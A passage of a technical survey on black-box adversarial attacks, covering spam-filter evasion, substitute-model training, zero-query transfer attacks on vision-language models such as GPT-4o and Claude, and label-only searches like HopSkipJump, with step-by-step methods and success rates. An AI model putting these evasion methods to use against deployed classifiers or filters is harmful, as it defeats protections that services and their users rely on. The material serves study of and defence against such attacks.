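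For some distributions, even in three or four dimensions, a learner restricted to sampled points needs on the order of 1/ε labels, however many unlabelled points it has. To get down to one disagreement in a million inputs, it needs about a million labels rather than about twenty. If the distribution covers every direction and puts no probability on any single plane, Sharma's restricted learner needs only slightly more labels than the unrestricted one, but it may first have to collect exponentially many unlabelled points. An attacker therefore has a large advantage when a service accepts any array of pixel values rather than somehow limiting queries to real photographs.

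### Filters that look for words

Most spam filters of the time checked whether each word was present or absent, so the spammer could not change a feature gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that for such a filter, even deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. If the spammer minds every change equally, they can still evade the filter with close to the fewest changes possible, without learning all the signs.

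In this method, the spammer starts from an accepted message and lists how it differs from the ideal one. The spammer undoes these changes one by one, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the message. Next the spammer tries to replace each pair of changes with a single new change. Every success reduces the number of changes by one, and the search ends when no reversal or replacement works.

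The final message has at most twice as many changes as the best one. If some accepted message had fewer than half as many, those changes would still have to be enough to get the message accepted, so the most useful of them would outweigh some pair of changes in the spammer's message. The spammer would already have replaced that pair with the single change.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which learn their weights in different ways. The filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, and used almost 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The spammer could add or disguise words from a dictionary list of 23,000, from the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or from 1,000 random words. For each filter and word list, they ran the attack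 1,000 times, each starting from one legitimate email and one spam email.

| Word list | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed | Median cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 | 1.136 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 | 1.167 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 | 1.105 |
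| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 | 1.108 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 | 1.120 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 | 1.158 |

There are about 10^6,924 ways to choose words from the dictionary list, but the median attack on naive Bayes took about eleven queries per word. In every setting, the median number of words changed was within 17% of the minimum possible, and no attack that got started ended more than 50% above that minimum. Using the 1,000 common words instead of the dictionary cut the number of queries by about nine tenths, but the spammer then had to change 34 words instead of 23 against naive Bayes.

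The table leaves out the runs in which the spammer found no sign witness, which made up 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. These runs failed because features outside the body of the email had too much influence on the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. They designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than efficient, so a specialised attack on the same filter would need well under 261,000 queries.

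### Evading a convex detector

Nelson and colleagues extended the result from linear filters to any two-class detector in which one class is convex. A linear filter is a special case because both sides of a flat boundary are convex. The attacker starts with an ideal input that the detector catches and another input that it allows.

Suppose the detected class is convex and the attacker measures cost by the l1 norm. The inputs with a cost of at most c form an l1 ball around the ideal input. In two dimensions this ball is a square on one corner, and in three it is an octahedron. In d dimensions it has 2d corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in a single feature, by c, either up or down.

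The attacker queries the corners. If the detector catches all of them, convexity implies that it also catches everything between them, which is the whole ball, so no successful evasion costs less than c. If the detector allows a corner, that corner is an evasion that costs c. The attacker therefore learns with at most 2d queries whether the lowest possible cost is above or below c, without exploring most of the boundary.

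A binary search on c does the rest. Because the attacker wants to come within a certain percentage of the lowest cost, each step tests the geometric mean of the current upper and lower limits. If the upper limit is at first G times the lower one, the number of steps needed to come within a factor of 1 + ε is

L = ⌈log2(log2 G / log2(1 + ε))⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

For a detector with 3,072 features, a starting gap of G = 1,000 and a tolerance of 10%, log2 G is 9.97 and log2 1.1 is 0.1375. Their ratio is 72.5, whose base-2 logarithm is 6.2, which rounds up to L = 7. The attacker therefore needs at most 2 × 3,072 × 7 = 43,008 queries. Often far fewer are enough, because once the detector allows one corner at cost c, the attacker can drop every direction in which the detector caught the corner at that cost. By convexity, the detector would also catch every smaller change in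 those directions.

Nelson and colleagues also describe a version that takes several binary-search steps in one direction before checking the others. In the example above, its guarantee of 43,015 queries is no better. With a tolerance of 0.02%, the search takes 16 steps, and this version lowers the guarantee from 98,304 queries to 55,312.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs at least max(d, L) queries, or 3,072 in the example. With fewer queries, all the points the detector has caught lie on a single flat surface, just as any three points in space lie on a plane. These points enclose no volume, so the detected region could be extremely thin, and the boundary could pass very close to the ideal input on either side of that surface.

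#### The effect of the norm

The corner search works because an l1 ball has so few corners, but an l2 ball is round and has none. Suppose the detector has caught every point the attacker has queried at a distance less than R. Convexity guarantees only that it also catches everything between those points, so a flat cut could still bring the boundary closer in any direction the attacker has not covered.

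To be sure that no cut comes closer than R/1.1, the attacker needs a queried point within about 25 degrees of every direction. On an ordinary globe, it takes at least 22 caps of that size to cover the surface. The number of caps grows exponentially with the dimension, and Nelson and colleagues derived from it a minimum of

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For d = 3,072 and the same starting gap of 1,000, the minimum depends heavily on how close to the optimum the attacker wants to come:

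| Cost of the evasion compared with the lowest possible | Queries needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10^1,167 |
| 2 times | 10^191 |
| 10 times | 5 million |
| 60 times | 3,072 |

The last figure comes from the general bound max(d, L), which is larger in that case. Under l2, the corner search achieves a factor of 60 with at most 43,008 queries, because the l2 ball that fits inside an l1 ball is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. Under the l-infinity norm, whose ball has 2^d corners, the minimum for a 10% tolerance is about 10^518 queries.

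Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per example. This is consistent with these minimums because the attacks have an easier task. They only have to find some change within a fixed limit, on networks that people have actually trained. The minimums are for attacks that must come within 10% of the smallest possible change, even on the worst detector that fits the assumptions.

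#### When the allowed class is convex

An anomaly detector may allow everything inside a ball around normal behaviour and flag the rest. The allowed class is then convex, and the corner search fails because the allowed region can touch an l1 ball between the ball's corners.

Nelson and colleagues instead used a random walk to test whether the allowed region intersects the ball of a given cost c. The attacker collects a random sample of points from the region, using queries to stay inside it. If none of them is in the ball, the attacker cuts the region through the centre of the sample and discards the part that faces away from the ball. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume, so the attacker soon either finds a point in the ball or can conclude that the region contains none.

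This works for every l_p norm with p of at least 1, including l2, so the exponential minimum above applies only when the detected class is the convex one. The number of queries grows as d^5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 3,072, that means about 3 × 10^17 queries, or nearly nine million years at a thousand queries a second.

Later algorithms need considerably fewer queries. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (Vempala, 2026) cites a method that minimises a linear cost over an unknown convex region with roughly d² queries. An attacker can use the same method to search for the nearest allowed input by treating the distance as one extra coordinate. For d = 3,072, d² is 9.4 million.

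Vempala proved that for linear costs this is close to the best possible. Any method, including a randomized one, needs at least a fixed multiple of d²/log² d queries on some region, even if the attacker only wants to know the optimum to within a factor of two. The previously proven minimum was proportional to d. For d = 3,072, d²/log² d is about 146,000, though the multiple is unknown.

The hard regions in the proof are long, thin boxes tilted at random, and the attacker must find the box's length. A query helps only if it lies close to the long direction, which depends on the positions of all d − 1 pairs of long sides. Each position takes d numbers to describe, so together they take about d². Vempala showed that a successful method must have at least e^(ad²/log d) possible outcomes, for some constant a. Even if each answer also identified a side that the query point lay beyond, a query would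 have at most 2d + 1 possible answers. Dividing the logarithm of the number of outcomes by the logarithm of the number of answers, as in the counting argument for C classes, gives a minimum on the order of d²/log² d queries.

#### Convexity in deep networks

Training a deep network does not guarantee that its regions are convex. An attacker can test the convexity assumption on the image service by querying the average of two photographs that the service labels "cat". Any other answer proves that the cat region is not convex, but no number of "cat" answers can prove that it is.

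Without convexity, the corner search can still find an adversarial example, for instance if changing one pixel value turns "cat" into "truck". But if all 6,144 corners return "cat", an adversarial example may still lie between them, so the attacker can no longer conclude that every smaller change would fail. Similarly, an attacker can use linear methods by treating the network as linear near a photograph, where measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that boundaries are often close to flat, but Lowd and Meek's guarantee no longer holds.

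Nelson and colleagues point out other obstacles, which also apply to simple detectors. The attacker may not know which features the detector uses, and the detector's answers may be noisy or hard to observe. A query also has to be a real object, such as an email or a program, and it may be difficult to build one with exactly the required features. Image classifiers are easier to attack in this respect because the pixel values are themselves the input.

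### Reaching half of a white-box attacker's success

All the methods above treat the classifier as fixed and unknown. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the result of a random process, since a different training set would have produced a slightly different boundary. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of inputs, their true labels and the developer's learning algorithm. The attacker doesn't know the training set or any random choices made in training, but knows everything else.

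Suppose a white-box attacker could fool a two-class classifier on a share η of all inputs, using changes up to a given l2 length. Głuch and Urbanke define the query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker fool the classifier on at least η/2 of inputs, for 99% of training sets. The attacker makes all the queries first and then must commit to a plan for altering every possible input, so the definition counts total queries rather than queries per input. They modelled the definition on the substitute-model attack by Papernot and colleagues.

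Their main theorem is another version of the counting argument. After q queries to a two-class oracle there are at most 2^q records, so the attacker chooses between at most 2^q plans. Let p be the largest share of possible classifiers on which any single plan succeeds. Together the plans succeed on at most a share 2^q × p. This has to be at least 0.99, so

q ≥ log2(0.99 / p).

If the best single plan works on one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of entropy, because even the best plan works on few classifiers when the boundary varies a lot from one training set to another.

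A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. In one task, the inputs lie on two parallel lines in a plane, one for each class, and the position of the boundary between them depends on where the training examples fall. Each stretch of boundary depends only on the examples near it, so a query in one place reveals nothing about the rest. The number of queries needed to map the boundary therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Mapping a straight-line classifier's boundary on the same task would take only two binary searches, however many examples it was trained on.

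The theorem is proved only for two-dimensional inputs, although Głuch and Urbanke expect similar behaviour in higher dimensions. It also applies only to attackers who reach a share 1 − λ of the white-box attacker's success, where λ is an unspecified number between 0 and 1, so it does not necessarily cover an attacker who is content with half that success.

Their other example is a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Its task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from those on a sphere of radius 1.3. The boundary it learns is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment with d = 500 in which such a network had an estimated error rate of 10^−20, yet a white-box attacker could fool it on about half of all inputs with changes of length 0.18.

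They argue that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d for this network. They prove this for a simplified version in which the errors form a single cap at a random position on one of the spheres, and they conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. They expect about d² queries to be enough, because an ellipsoid has about d² adjustable numbers.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of queries that rises with the classifier's accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's error rate, and suppose each point within the attacker's reach is mislabelled for at most a fraction Cδ of training sets. Then the attacker needs at least about log2(η / (3Cδ)) queries. For the network on the spheres, with η = 0.5 and δ = 10^−20, the bound is 64 queries if C is 1, and lower if C is larger. For a two-class photograph classifier that mislabels 4% of images and that a white-box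 attacker can always fool, the bound is about three queries.

So the guarantee for an ordinary deep network is very weak. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that neural networks may be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against attackers with few queries. Transferability is another reason to think so. If adversarial examples made on the attacker's own model fool most networks trained for the same task, then one plan works on a large share of the possible classifiers, p is close to 1, and the bound falls to zero. The attacker may then need no queries to reach half of the white-box attacker's success.

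## Training a substitute model on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues gave the first widely used way to attack a classifier without the impractical number of queries needed to map its decision boundary. Their attacker trains a substitute model on a few thousand labels obtained from the target, then crafts adversarial examples against the substitute. The attack relies on transferability, meaning that examples that fool one model often fool another.

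How many queries this takes depends on which images the attacker asks the oracle to label. Gaussian noise failed, so the attacker builds a training set out of a few realistic images:

1. Collect a small starting set of inputs like those the oracle was built for, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. A convolutional network, a common type that looks for the same small patterns all over an image, is a sensible guess for an image classifier.
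3. Query the oracle for the label of every new image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on all the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images, and return to step 3.

The fifth step is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian J_F of the substitute F is a table of slopes, which show how fast each class score changes as each input value changes. For an image x, the attacker takes the row for Õ(x), the label the oracle gave, and keeps only the signs of its slopes. Each input value then moves up or down by a fixed step λ, according to its sign. If S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, the next set is

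S_(ρ+1) = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x in S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ.

This step changes the score at least as much as any other that moves each value by at most λ, as long as the slopes stay roughly constant over the step. If all d slopes are the same size, it changes the score about √d times as much as a typical random step, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and 55 times for a photograph on the image service. The new images therefore lie in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, where an error in its boundary is most likely to show up. A positive λ raises the substitute's score for the oracle's label, so if the oracle gives the new image a different label, the next round of training can use that label to correct the substitute.

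### How the number of queries grows

Each round doubles the set of images. The attacker keeps the old labels and queries each image only once, so ρ rounds from n starting images take n × 2^ρ queries in total.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a method for drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first σ rounds double the set as before. In each later round, the attacker draws κ images, with every image equally likely, and makes new versions of only those. The total is then

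n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, nine rounds take 800 + 400 × 6 = 3,200 queries:

| Rounds (ρ) | Queries with doubling | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 3,200 |

(The paper's own example puts ten rounds into the formula, which gives 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.)

The same paper also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. With a neural network trained on MNIST as the oracle, the original method used 51,200 queries over nine rounds to produce a substitute that agreed with the oracle on 78.01% of test digits. Reversing the sign raised agreement to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling as well lowered agreement to 82.90%, still higher than with the original method, but required only 3,200 queries.

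### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, without being told its architecture or parameters. To start the substitute's training set, they wrote 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds and 6,400 labels, the substitute classified only 67.00% of MNIST test digits correctly.

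They then altered 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇c(F, x, y)).

Here c is the substitute's loss, which rises as its answer moves away from the correct label y, and ∇c contains the slope of that loss for each pixel. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the altered digits. A second substitute, which started from 150 digits in the MNIST test set, reached 81.20% accuracy, and 84.24% of its adversarial examples transferred. Training it took 9,600 queries, according to the doubling formula. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of images attacked, because a trained substitute can produce adversarial examples without further queries.

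The attack needed even fewer queries against classifiers that the researchers trained on the same digits using Amazon and Google services. The table shows the share of altered digits that each oracle mislabelled at ε = 0.3. The attacker's substitute was either a neural network or logistic regression, a linear model that scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
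|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both classifiers mislabelled about 8% of unaltered digits, so the alterations caused most of these errors. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was itself a logistic regression. With 784 pixels and ten classes, such a model has 7,850 parameters. 800 labels carry at most about 2,660 bits, or a third of a bit per parameter, so the attacker fooled the classifier without coming close to an exact copy of it.

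### Why a poor copy can be good enough

The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the substitute's slopes, so a substitute can give many wrong labels and still produce useful changes to the input. Papernot and colleagues found that these signs matched between their substitutes and the oracle far more often than they would by chance, especially in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

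A substitute helps even if it agrees only modestly with the oracle. Suppose the oracle is linear near x, all its slopes are the same size, and the substitute gets the slope's sign right for 60% of the pixels. The wrong 40% cancel two thirds of the effect of the right 60%, so the oracle's score moves a fifth as far as in a white-box attack with the same ε. For a digit, this is still 5.6 times as far as random signs would typically move it, and with an ε five times as large, the attacker can move the score as far as the white-box attack would.

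Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated, based on three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier. Adversarial examples from the least accurate substitute (60.12% accuracy) transferred at least as well as those from the other two (71.42% accuracy). Their comparison of nine architectures on MNIST is less clear. At ε = 0.4, the three substitutes without convolutional layers were 69% to 71% accurate, and 43% to 54% of their adversarial examples transferred. Five convolutional substitutes were 75% to 79% accurate, with transfer rates of 61% to 66%. The ninth, which had the same architecture as the target, was best on both measures. More accurate substitutes therefore transferred better overall, but the most accurate of the five convolutional ones did not transfer best, so the kind of model seems to matter more than a few points of accuracy.

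*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the weaker version of the claim. The researchers saved a copy of their substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier every five passes through the substitute's initial training data. Its accuracy kept rising, but the success rate of its adversarial examples peaked early and then declined. An attacker who picks the most accurate substitute may therefore not get the most effective adversarial examples.

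The attack's success also depends on the type of target model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow made adversarial examples for several kinds of digit classifier and tried them on the others. Depending on which model the examples were made for, decision trees mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, and a deep network between 0.82% and 38.27%. Amazon's logistic regression was an easy target, so 800 queries is a poor estimate of how many an attack on a deep network would need.

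### Smaller changes and harder images

The early success rates also depended on large perturbations. An ε of 0.3 shifts each pixel by up to 77 of its 255 levels. People can still read a black and white digit after such a change, but researchers who attack colour photographs often allow a shift of only 8 levels. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the transfer rate fell from 85.22% at ε = 0.5 to 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

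Their traffic-sign experiment is a better guide to the image service, because the pictures have the same 3,072 values. It started from 500 or 1,000 real images and ran for six rounds, which by the doubling formula takes 32,000 or 64,000 queries. Between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.3. (The researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, so this ε is not the same size as the one for digits.)

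Shi and colleagues retested the method on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels and 150,000 queries, nearly 190 times as many as the smallest attacks on Amazon and Google had used. It succeeded on 7% to 11% of images, depending on how they made adversarial examples from the substitute, and on 2% to 3% when the attack had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance. They ran it as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it carefully, but even success rates several times higher would be far below the MNIST results.

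A developer can also make transfer harder by training the classifier on adversarial examples. When Papernot and colleagues did this for an MNIST classifier with changes of ε = 0.3, the substitute attack's success rate at that size fell to 1.31%. When they trained with changes of 0.15 instead, 38.54% of the substitute's examples at ε = 0.3 fooled the classifier, compared with 10.12% of examples made from the classifier's own slopes. Papernot and colleagues explain that such training can flatten the slopes around each image without moving the boundary far enough away. The flattened slopes give a white-box attacker little guidance, but the substitute's slopes are still useful because it had no such training.

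### Training on generated images

Needing realistic starting images used to hold attackers back in specialised fields such as medical imaging. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes data-free extraction, which queries the target with synthetic images instead. Early versions trained an image generator from scratch alongside the substitute. The generator's first images were little better than noise, so the attacker wasted thousands of queries before it produced anything useful.

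Diffusion models, which many public image generators use, avoid this start-up stage because they can already generate realistic images. Shi and colleagues gave one such model, Stable Diffusion, prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and generated 200,000 images for each dataset. They first trained the substitute with the class names as labels, which required no oracle queries, and then trained it further on the oracle's labels for some of the images.

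On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before the first query and 87.86% accurate after 200,000 queries, while the oracle's accuracy was about 93%. Most of the substitute's accuracy therefore came from knowing the names of the classes, which many services publish. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the substitute started at 45.5% and reached 60.51% after 150,000 queries, compared with 79.89% for the oracle.

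The best of these attacks on the CIFAR-10 oracle succeeded on 70.79% of images with 150,000 queries and the limit of 8 levels. That figure is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 99.32% for the same type of attack with 200,000 queries, and a third more queries could hardly explain the difference.

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, searched Stable Diffusion's internal space of images for pictures on which the oracle was uncertain. Their substitutes reached this fidelity to an oracle that returns only labels:

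| Images | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

A ready-made generator helps most when the attacker can make few queries. An older method that trained its generator from scratch agreed with the CIFAR-10 oracle on only 25.1% of images after 2,000 queries, but after 100,000 it was slightly ahead, at 85.2%. Seeing all the scores also helped most when there were few queries, raising agreement with the CIFAR-10 oracle from 41.5% to 58.3% at 2,000 queries and from 83.1% to 88.5% at 100,000.

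These numbers are rough guides at best. Thesia and Suthar's search measures uncertainty from the oracle's class probabilities, so it is unclear what guided the search in tests where the oracle returned only labels. The two teams also got very different results from the same older method. In Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it still did no better than random guessing after 5,000 queries, while Thesia and Suthar measured 25.1% agreement after 2,000 and 62.3% after 10,000. For the image service, 10,000 to 100,000 queries seems a reasonable estimate for training a substitute that agrees with it on 70% to 85% of ordinary photographs. These agreement figures do not show how many of the substitute's adversarial examples would transfer.

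### Using public models without any queries

An attacker may not need to train a substitute if someone has already published a suitable model. Researchers usually call a model in this role a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out the strict version of the attack, in which the attacker sends the oracle no queries while making the adversarial examples.

Much of the recent work attacks large models that answer questions about images in words, rather than classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. An attack on these models usually counts as successful if the model describes an altered picture as if it were a different one the attacker had chosen, so the success rates cannot be compared directly with the misclassification rates above.

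The usual surrogates are CLIP models, public networks trained to match images with their captions. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) used three of them and reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks transfer better as the attacker adds surrogates, and also achieved a success rate above 90% against GPT-4o. A change that fools many models is less likely to depend on features peculiar to one of them.

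Other attacks on GPT-4o were much less successful. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies AI agents that are supposed to respect price limits, reports success rates of 13% and 16% with single surrogates, 41% with the two combined and 45% with four. Adding the second surrogate therefore helped much more than adding the next two. The paper describes these figures as rounded and descriptive.

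Newer models vary widely in how well they resist transfer attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) allowed changes of up to 16 levels per value. Its attack succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, where earlier attacks had managed at most 36%. It succeeded at least 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these attacks used queries, so being newer or more capable does not by itself protect a model from transfer.

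The variation probably depends partly on how closely the surrogate resembles the part of the oracle that processes images. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a preliminary test in which an attack's success rate was 82% on a CLIP model, 52% on a related model, EVA-CLIP, and 45% and 39% on two models of other types. Adding two non-CLIP surrogates raised the success rates on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. The direction of transfer also matters. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 much less often than examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3.

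The attacker may not need a separate perturbation for each image. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single perturbation, made with public CLIP models, that can be added to many images and transfers across datasets, models and tasks.

A zero-query attack can fail on the image the attacker cares about. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on the target model, and an attacker who sends no queries cannot find out which examples worked. Checking takes one query per example. If a share T of examples transfers, attempts are independent, and any success will do, the attacker needs about 1/T checks on average, or two when T is one half. Attempts may not be independent when the attacker must alter one particular photograph, because every version made with the same surrogates may fail for the same reason.

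A few queries can also improve the surrogates. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that use the oracle's labels to fine-tune the surrogates or to weight each one. In other hybrids, the attacker starts from an adversarial example that failed to transfer and runs a search that queries the oracle directly.

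## Searching for one misclassified input

If the oracle misclassifies none of the transferred examples made from a photograph, the attacker can search for a misclassified version by querying the oracle directly. The search requires no substitute or training data, but each new image needs its own set of queries. As before, x is a photograph that the service labels "cat", and r0 is the l2 distance from x to the nearest point on the boundary.

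### The Boundary Attack

Small changes to x are useless to an attacker with label-only access. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead starts on the other side of the boundary, with an image that the oracle does not label "cat", such as random static. It then moves this image towards x while keeping the label wrong. For a targeted attack, it starts with a real photograph of the target class.

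In each round, the attack first takes a small random sidestep that leaves the distance to x unchanged, and queries the result. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards x and queries again. Whenever the answer is "cat", it undoes the step.

The attack also uses the answers to set the length of its steps. Near a flat boundary, about half of all random sidesteps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. It shortens the steps towards x in a similar way, and the search ends when they are close to zero.

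On ResNet-50, a widely used network for ImageNet photographs, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed 7 runs of the network and 37 gradient calculations. The changes were about equally small, with a median l2 length of 0.12 for the Boundary Attack and 0.11 for DeepFool (converted from the squared distances that Brendel and colleagues report). On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's median was 0.13. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level gives a length of 0.22, so rounding to whole levels might undo the attack's change. An attacker on the image service would therefore have no reason to search for that long.

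Much larger changes can still go unnoticed. In one targeted example, the attack started with a picture of a Dalmatian and changed it towards a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could no longer see the dog, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. They ignored the confidence scores that Clarifai returned and used only the top name. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most changes were roughly 8 to 25 levels per value, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

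The Boundary Attack succeeded against defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's gradients vanish around ordinary images. Its median change to CIFAR-10 images grew only from 0.13 to 0.20. The fast gradient sign method, which relies on gradients, failed completely against distilled networks.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes most of its queries because it picks its steps blindly. HopSkipJumpAttack, or HopSkipJump for short, spends its queries on finding out which way the boundary faces. It repeats four steps:

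1. Run a binary search between x and an image with a wrong label, to find a point b on the boundary. On the image service this takes 18 queries.
2. Take short steps from b in n random directions u_1, …, u_n and query each result. Let φ_i be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is "cat". The average of the products φ_i u_i is an estimate of the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary.
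3. Move from b along the estimated normal, away from the cat region. If the new image turns out to be a "cat", halve the step and try again.
4. Return to the first step, with the new image as the one with the wrong label.

The average in the second step works because it adds directions that lead out of the cat region and subtracts directions that lead into it. The parts of these directions that run along the boundary are unrelated to the classifier's answers, so they mostly cancel. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimate in a newer attack.

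Moving away from x in the third step helps the attacker find a boundary point closer to x. Suppose the boundary is flat and b lies far to one side of the boundary point closest to x. If the attacker moves a distance s straight out from the boundary at b and then searches along the line back to x, that line meets the boundary at a point whose sideways distance is r0/(r0 + s) times that of b. A step of length r0 therefore halves the sideways distance.

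By default, HopSkipJump tries 100 random directions in the first round and 100√t in round t, because later rounds need a more accurate estimate of the boundary's normal. Each round also uses 18 queries for the binary search and a couple to choose the step length, so 1,000 queries allow about five rounds on the image service, and 10,000 allow about 26.

### Cheaper searches with labels

Later label-only attacks save queries by avoiding either the estimate of the normal or the precise binary search.

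RayS measures changes by the l-infinity norm and searches only directions in which every value moves by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of d plus and minus signs. It starts with all plus signs, which brightens the picture. It then tries flipping the signs in one half of the list, then in the other, then in each quarter, and so on with smaller blocks. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction, and uses binary search to measure how close.

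Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that the attacker needs to know only which of two directions is better, and can find out without measuring either distance precisely. Their attack makes two new directions by flipping a different block in each, and tries both at the best distance found so far. If both answers are "cat", the attack drops both directions because neither is an improvement. If only one answer is "cat", the other direction is better. If neither is "cat", the attack tries a shorter distance and continues until the two answers differ.

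The best distance to try is the median of the likely boundary distances. If each direction has a probability a of crossing the boundary by that distance, independently of the other, the answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at a = 1/2. The attacker then needs two tries on average, each taking two queries, for a total of four queries per pair of directions. Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 to 3.9, while RayS used about ten queries on the binary search for a single direction.

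Their attack needed 51 to 197 comparisons on average, depending on the network, to make an ImageNet classifier misclassify a photograph. By then it had tried roughly 100 to 400 directions, and its smallest blocks still contained about 600 to 2,400 values each. The search therefore involved a few hundred adjustable signs, although the photograph has 150,528 values, so the number of pixels has little effect on how many comparisons the attack needs.

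SurFree measures distance in l2. It takes the line from x to the current boundary point b, adds one random direction, and searches only in the plane that contains both. If the boundary is flat, it cuts this plane in a straight line. The point on that line closest to x forms a right angle with x and b, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment from x to b. A binary search along the circle finds it. No point on the circle is farther from x than b is, so the search cannot make the result worse. SurFree then repeats this with a new random direction. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, reports that SurFree can produce an adversarial example with at most 500 queries.

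CGBA, a later attack, also searches along a half-circle, but it chooses the plane using an estimate of the boundary's normal, similar to HopSkipJump's, instead of a random direction.

### Searching with scores

An attacker who sees the scores can start at x itself, because S changes even while the label remains "cat".

The obvious approach is to measure the slope of S for each value in turn. The attacker raises value i by a small amount h, queries, lowers it by h instead, and queries again. The slope is about

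(S(x + h e_i) − S(x − h e_i)) / 2h,

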